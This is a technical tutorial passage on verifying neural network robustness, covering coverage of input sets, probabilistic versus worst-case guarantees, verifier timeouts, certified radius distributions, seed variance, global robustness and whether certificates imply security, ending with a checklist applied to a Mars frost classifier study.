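Suppose a fixed camera photographs a dial, and a network reads the dial from the 32 by 32 colour images. The proposed input set is an l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 around one photograph. Over several days, the engineer takes 500 more photographs while the dial shows the same value. If 310 of them lie inside the ball, coverage is 62%, give or take about 4 percentage points. Photographs taken seconds apart would be nearly identical, so 500 of those would give much less information about real variation.

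The 190 photographs outside the ball show which kinds of variation the specification lacks. Perhaps 120 are darker because of clouds, 50 are shifted because the camera mount vibrates, and 20 contain a faulty pixel. A ball containing all of them would need a very large radius. The engineer can instead add a brightness parameter and keep the radius of 8/255 for noise, which might raise coverage to 86%. Adding parameters for the camera's position could raise it to 96%. Replacing the camera may be the easiest way to deal with the faulty pixel in the last 20 photographs.

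High coverage doesn't show that a set is realistic, because a box that contains every possible image covers everything. The engineer also has to check whether points inside the set can occur and whether a person would still read the same value from them, because, as explained for images, the correct label can change inside a large pixel box. Random points from a pixel box mostly look like faint noise, so extreme points are more useful to inspect, such as the point in the box closest to a photograph of a different reading.

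If real variants fall just outside the box and the label stays the same there, the engineer can widen the box. If the box contains impossible points or points with another label, the engineer should narrow it. If the box both misses real variants and contains such points, it needs a different shape.

The final coverage figure should come from fresh recordings, because a bounding box built from 1,000 recordings contains all of them by construction. For a single continuous measurement, a new value falls within the range of n earlier ones with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1), or 99.8% for n = 1,000. But if each recording has 3,072 measurements that vary independently, a new recording falls within all the ranges only 0.2% of the time. Reaching 99% would take about 611,000 recordings. If one cause moves all the measurements up and down together, 1,000 recordings are enough for 99.8%.

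Coverage may be below 100% even when every fresh variant falls inside the box. If 300 independent variants all fall inside, the engineer can be 95% confident that coverage is at least 99%, because the chance of that result at 99% coverage is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

### Why narrow tails matter with many inputs

Checking each coordinate separately can be badly misleading. If each of 3,072 coordinates stays within its bounds with probability 0.999, independently of the others, all of them do so with probability

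0.999³⁰⁷² ≈ 0.046, or 4.6%.

For the five inputs of ACAS Xu, the same calculation gives 99.5%. The table shows the effect for independent, normally distributed noise, with the box's half-width measured in standard deviations.

| Half-width | One coordinate inside | All 5 inside | All 3,072 inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.4% | 79% | about 1 in 10⁶² |
| 3 | 99.73% | 98.7% | 0.025% |
| 4 | 99.994% | 99.97% | 82% |
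| 4.65 | 99.9997% | 99.998% | 99% |

For the earlier example of camera noise of 2 levels, increasing the box's radius from 8 to 9.3 levels would raise coverage from 82% to 99%. Independent noise is close to the worst case for coverage. When neighbouring pixels change together, as they do when a cloud passes, a narrower box may be enough, but only measuring whole images can show this.

### When a probabilistic guarantee fits better

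A box with a half-width of 4.65 standard deviations contains 99% of the noisy copies, but a point drawn uniformly from the box is typically 2.7 times as far from the centre, in l2 distance, as a noisy copy. A proof has to rule out failures everywhere in the box, including at these distant points that random noise rarely reaches.

If random noise is the only concern, the engineer can run the network on noisy copies of the input instead. If 3,000 copies produce no failures, the failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in a million at the same confidence takes about 3 million copies without a failure, which is still practical for a small network.

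This works when nobody chooses the inputs to cause harm, the engineer can sample the real variation, and the system can tolerate occasional failures. At 30 images a second, a failure rate of 0.1% means a wrong answer about every 33 seconds on average. A worst-case proof is the better choice against an attacker or when nobody knows how often different conditions occur.

In randomised smoothing, the probability is instead the chance that the random samples led to a wrong guarantee. Public leaderboards usually require at least 99.9% confidence, according to *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023). The sampling is so slow that researchers typically test these methods on 1% of the ImageNet validation images.

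*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes a substitute that needs less computation, with only one run of the network for the certification step. Its guarantees are marginal, meaning they limit errors on average over inputs, so the error rate can still be higher for one group, such as photographs taken at night. The guarantees hold only if the sample used to set up the method resembles the inputs the network receives in use.

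### Proved, refuted or timed out

A local robustness proof shows that a network's answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks whose outputs can't change quickly, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note that a model that is confidently wrong about an input stays so throughout the neighbourhood around that input. *When Certificates Fail* (2026), a paper on devices that interpret nerve signals, reports that a certificate can pass while the task fails, and recommends publishing attack results and statistical tests alongside the certificate.

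Before retraining the network because of a counterexample, the engineer should run it on the deployed software, where the violation may not occur because of floating-point differences, and then check whether the input can occur in practice. If it can't, the specification needs a constraint that excludes it and others like it, and the verifier has to run again. Until then, it remains unknown whether the network satisfies the property on inputs that can occur, as in the two-sensor example.

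If the counterexample is plausible, the network has a fault. The engineer can add the input to the test set, search nearby for similar failures and estimate how often they would occur. Shrinking the box to exclude the counterexample would make the proof succeed without fixing the fault.

A timeout leaves the property undecided, so timeouts make the share of robust images uncertain. Afzal and colleagues list all outcomes for their MNIST networks. For the six-layer network at a radius of 0.03, the verifier proved 402 images robust, found counterexamples for 313 and timed out on 125. The robust share therefore lies between 48% and 63%. For the four-layer network, it lies between 56% and 63%. Counting only proofs would make the four-layer network look more robust, although the two may be equally robust. At 0.05, the range for the six-layer network is 12% to 40%.

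The engineer can try to resolve a timeout by using a stronger attack, shrinking the box, splitting it into parts, or choosing a verifier better suited to how the network was trained. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) proposes first running a verifier that needs little compute, then passing only the inputs it fails to verify to other verifiers.

### The largest provable radius for each input

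Certified accuracy counts an image the same whether the verifier can barely prove it robust at the stated radius or could prove it robust at ten times that radius. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues therefore estimate the largest provable radius for each input. Like Zhang and colleagues, they try different radii, but they test two at once because a proof at the larger radius also proves robustness at the smaller one. For their MNIST networks, this took about 12 queries and almost two hours per image.

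The distributions show that the choice of radius can decide which network looks better, so results at a single radius aren't enough to compare two networks. At a radius of 0.012, one network was robust on 100% of the training images it classified correctly, and another on 93%. At 0.04, the first was robust on only 49% and the second on 66%.

For 11 of 12 conventionally trained MNIST networks, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, but for most of the adversarially trained networks they were not. Bosman and colleagues suggest that the log-normal pattern could help estimate a network's robustness from fewer inputs. That seems risky for safety, where the few inputs with the smallest radii matter most, because a sample of about 100 images contains little information about them.

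On harder images, timeouts make the radii uncertain. For one adversarially trained traffic-sign network, the average gap between the largest proved radius and the smallest radius with a known counterexample was 0.048 (about 12/255), which is wider than the usual radius of 8/255. For a CIFAR-10 network, the verifier settled no queries for 62% of the images. A useful plot therefore shows one curve for the proofs and another for the counterexamples, with the undecided range between them.

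Very different sets of radii can have the same average, so the average can't replace the distribution. If nine images have a radius of 0 and one has a radius of 1, the average is 0.1, the same as for ten images with a radius of 0.1 each. Sun (2025), in *Average Certified Radius Is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, recommends that researchers stop using this average for smoothing methods.

A single figure also doesn't show how much results differ between training runs. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed, which determines the random choices in training. Their accuracies were nearly identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At a radius of 0.007, the verifier proved robustness for an average of 54.3 of 100 images, with a standard deviation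 of 28.9 between networks. The average was 81.6 at 0.006 and 22.3 at 0.008, so a small change in the radius also made a large difference.

They compare this with 11 papers that report improvements of 2 to 10 percentage points without confidence intervals, and conclude that such gains are unconvincing. The comparison is weaker evidence against those papers than it seems, because it uses networks with ordinary training. Networks trained for verification can vary much less, as De Palma's did in repeated CIFAR-10 runs. Papers should therefore repeat the training and report the spread.

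Choosing the best seed isn't a safe solution either. Le and Cao split the 100 test images into halves and checked whether networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation was at least 0.97 on MNIST but as low as 0.31 on images of the surface of Mars. Chance may explain much of the weak correlation. For most radii, the Mars networks' results had a standard deviation of 5 to 6 images, and independent coin tosses with the same averages would give 4 to 5.

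### Guarantees for inputs nobody has tested

All these figures come from boxes around known inputs. A global robustness property covers every possible input. It can't require the class to stay the same under every small change, because any classifier that uses at least two classes has inputs right next to a decision boundary.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, avoid this by considering only confident answers. They measure confidence as the highest class score minus the second highest. For a given kind of change, their program VHAGaR looks for the smallest threshold δ such that

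if the confidence at x is at least δ, no allowed change to x alters the class.

Once δ is known, checking a new input takes one run of the network. Finding δ is much harder, because x is not fixed and VHAGaR has to analyse two copies of the network, one for x and one for the changed input. It gives both copies to a mixed-integer solver and uses attacks to narrow the search. With a three-hour limit, the average gap between its lower and upper bounds on δ was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou. The networks had between 20 and 2,077 units, far fewer than those in most local benchmarks.

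One example tests whether blackening a 3 by 3 square in the middle of an MNIST image can make a network classify a 2 as a 3. VHAGaR found the exact threshold above which inputs are safe. An estimate from 70,000 dataset images was only a third as high, so using it would have classed some vulnerable inputs as safe. However, those inputs may not be digits. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen include meaningless noise because nobody has formally defined a meaningful image. For real digits, the lower estimate may be closer to the true threshold, but it is unproven.

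A high threshold can also make the guarantee useless, because few real images may reach it. A report of global robustness should therefore state what share of correctly classified test images exceeds δ.

Some networks have a global guarantee by design. If no change to the input can alter the output by more than L times its size, measured in the same norm, Brau and colleagues give the certified radius as

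(highest score − second highest score) / (L·2^(1/q)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For the l-infinity norm, q is 1 and the denominator is 2L. With L = 1, this is the rule for SortNet described earlier. The formula also applies to ordinary networks, but their L is usually unknown. Multiplying the limits for each layer gives a valid L, but it is typically far too high, which makes the certified radius tiny.

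### Does a certificate make a system secure?

A position paper by Cullen and colleagues (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security. A certificate guarantees that the predicted class stays the same within a certain distance of the input the system received. It doesn't show whether an attacker has already altered that input, and an altered input can also be certified. The paper also discusses inputs that receive no certificate and attacks that don't match the norm of the guarantee.

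Whether the objection holds depends on how much the attacker can change each pixel. Suppose a photograph lies 0.010 from the nearest class boundary, and the system accepts only answers certified at a radius of 0.031 (8/255). An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.031 can push the image about 0.021 beyond the boundary. That is too close to the boundary for the required certificate, so the system rejects the image. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.060 can push it 0.050 beyond the boundary, where the wrong answer may well receive a certificate.

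*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* describes certificates as a sign that a prediction can be trusted even if someone has altered the input. In the example, this is true for alterations up to the attacker's assumed limit of 0.031. In a 2023 paper defending certification, Mangal and colleagues likewise pointed out that if the received input has a certificate at least as large as the attacker's limit, the original input must have had the same class.

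A system that used the contest's CNN-7 at 8/255 and rejected every answer without a proof would withhold 38% of the correct ones. It would also need each proof in time to use the answer, so Mangal and colleagues favour networks trained to work with fast certificates.

They also prove that no attack within the certified radius can push accuracy below the certified accuracy. The theorem assumes that images of different classes are at least two radii apart and that the correct label never changes within one radius. The altered MNIST digits described earlier cast doubt on this at a radius of 0.3. The theorem also concerns average accuracy over the population the test images come from, so it doesn't cover an attacker who picks the photograph.

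Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the complaints about pixel balls. Their main defence is that nobody can formally specify general similarity between images. A second network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. This is a good argument against a learned judge, but it doesn't apply to rotation or brightness changes, which can be written as formulas. Cullen's conclusion is therefore right for most deployed systems, but a certificate is still useful when there is evidence for the assumed limit on the attacker.

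### A checklist, applied to a claim about Mars

Le and Cao also trained ten networks to recognise frost in images of the surface of Mars, which they present as a safety-critical task. At a radius of 0.0003, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 77.3 of 100 images on average. The table lists the questions a reader would need answered before relying on that figure.

| Question | Answer for the frost networks |
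|---|---|
| What property did the verifier prove? | The answer stays the same. By the paper's definition, a stable wrong answer also counts, and accuracy is about 84%. |
| What does the box represent? | Small changes such as sensor noise, but the radius doesn't come from a measurement of that noise. |
| What are the units of the radius? | The paper doesn't say. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the radius is 0.08 of one 8-bit grey level. If it applies after normalisation, it is probably even smaller. |
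| Where is the box? | Around a greyscale image already reduced to 28 by 28 pixels, not around the original image. |
| How many real variants does it cover? | Nobody measured this. If the reduced image has 8-bit values, the box contains no other such image. |
| Are the points inside possible, with the same label? | The label is safe, because the changes are invisible. Most points lie between the values that an 8-bit file can store. |
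| What happened to the other images? | The results give only the number of proofs, so counterexamples and timeouts (after five minutes) are not separate. |
| How many inputs did they test? | The first 100 test images, which leaves a margin of error of about 8 percentage points for a single network. |
| Does the result depend on the radius? | Yes. At 0.0009, still less than a quarter of a grey level on the same scale, the average falls to 39.1. |
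| Does it depend on the training run? | Yes. The standard deviation between networks is 6.0 images at 0.0003 and 11.8 at 0.0009. |

Le and Cao chose radii at which some proofs succeed and others fail so that they could measure differences between training runs. Their figure is sound evidence about those differences, but it doesn't show that a frost detector can tolerate the variation in a real camera's images. To find out, an engineer could measure how much the pixels vary across repeated images of the same ground and build the input set from those measurements.
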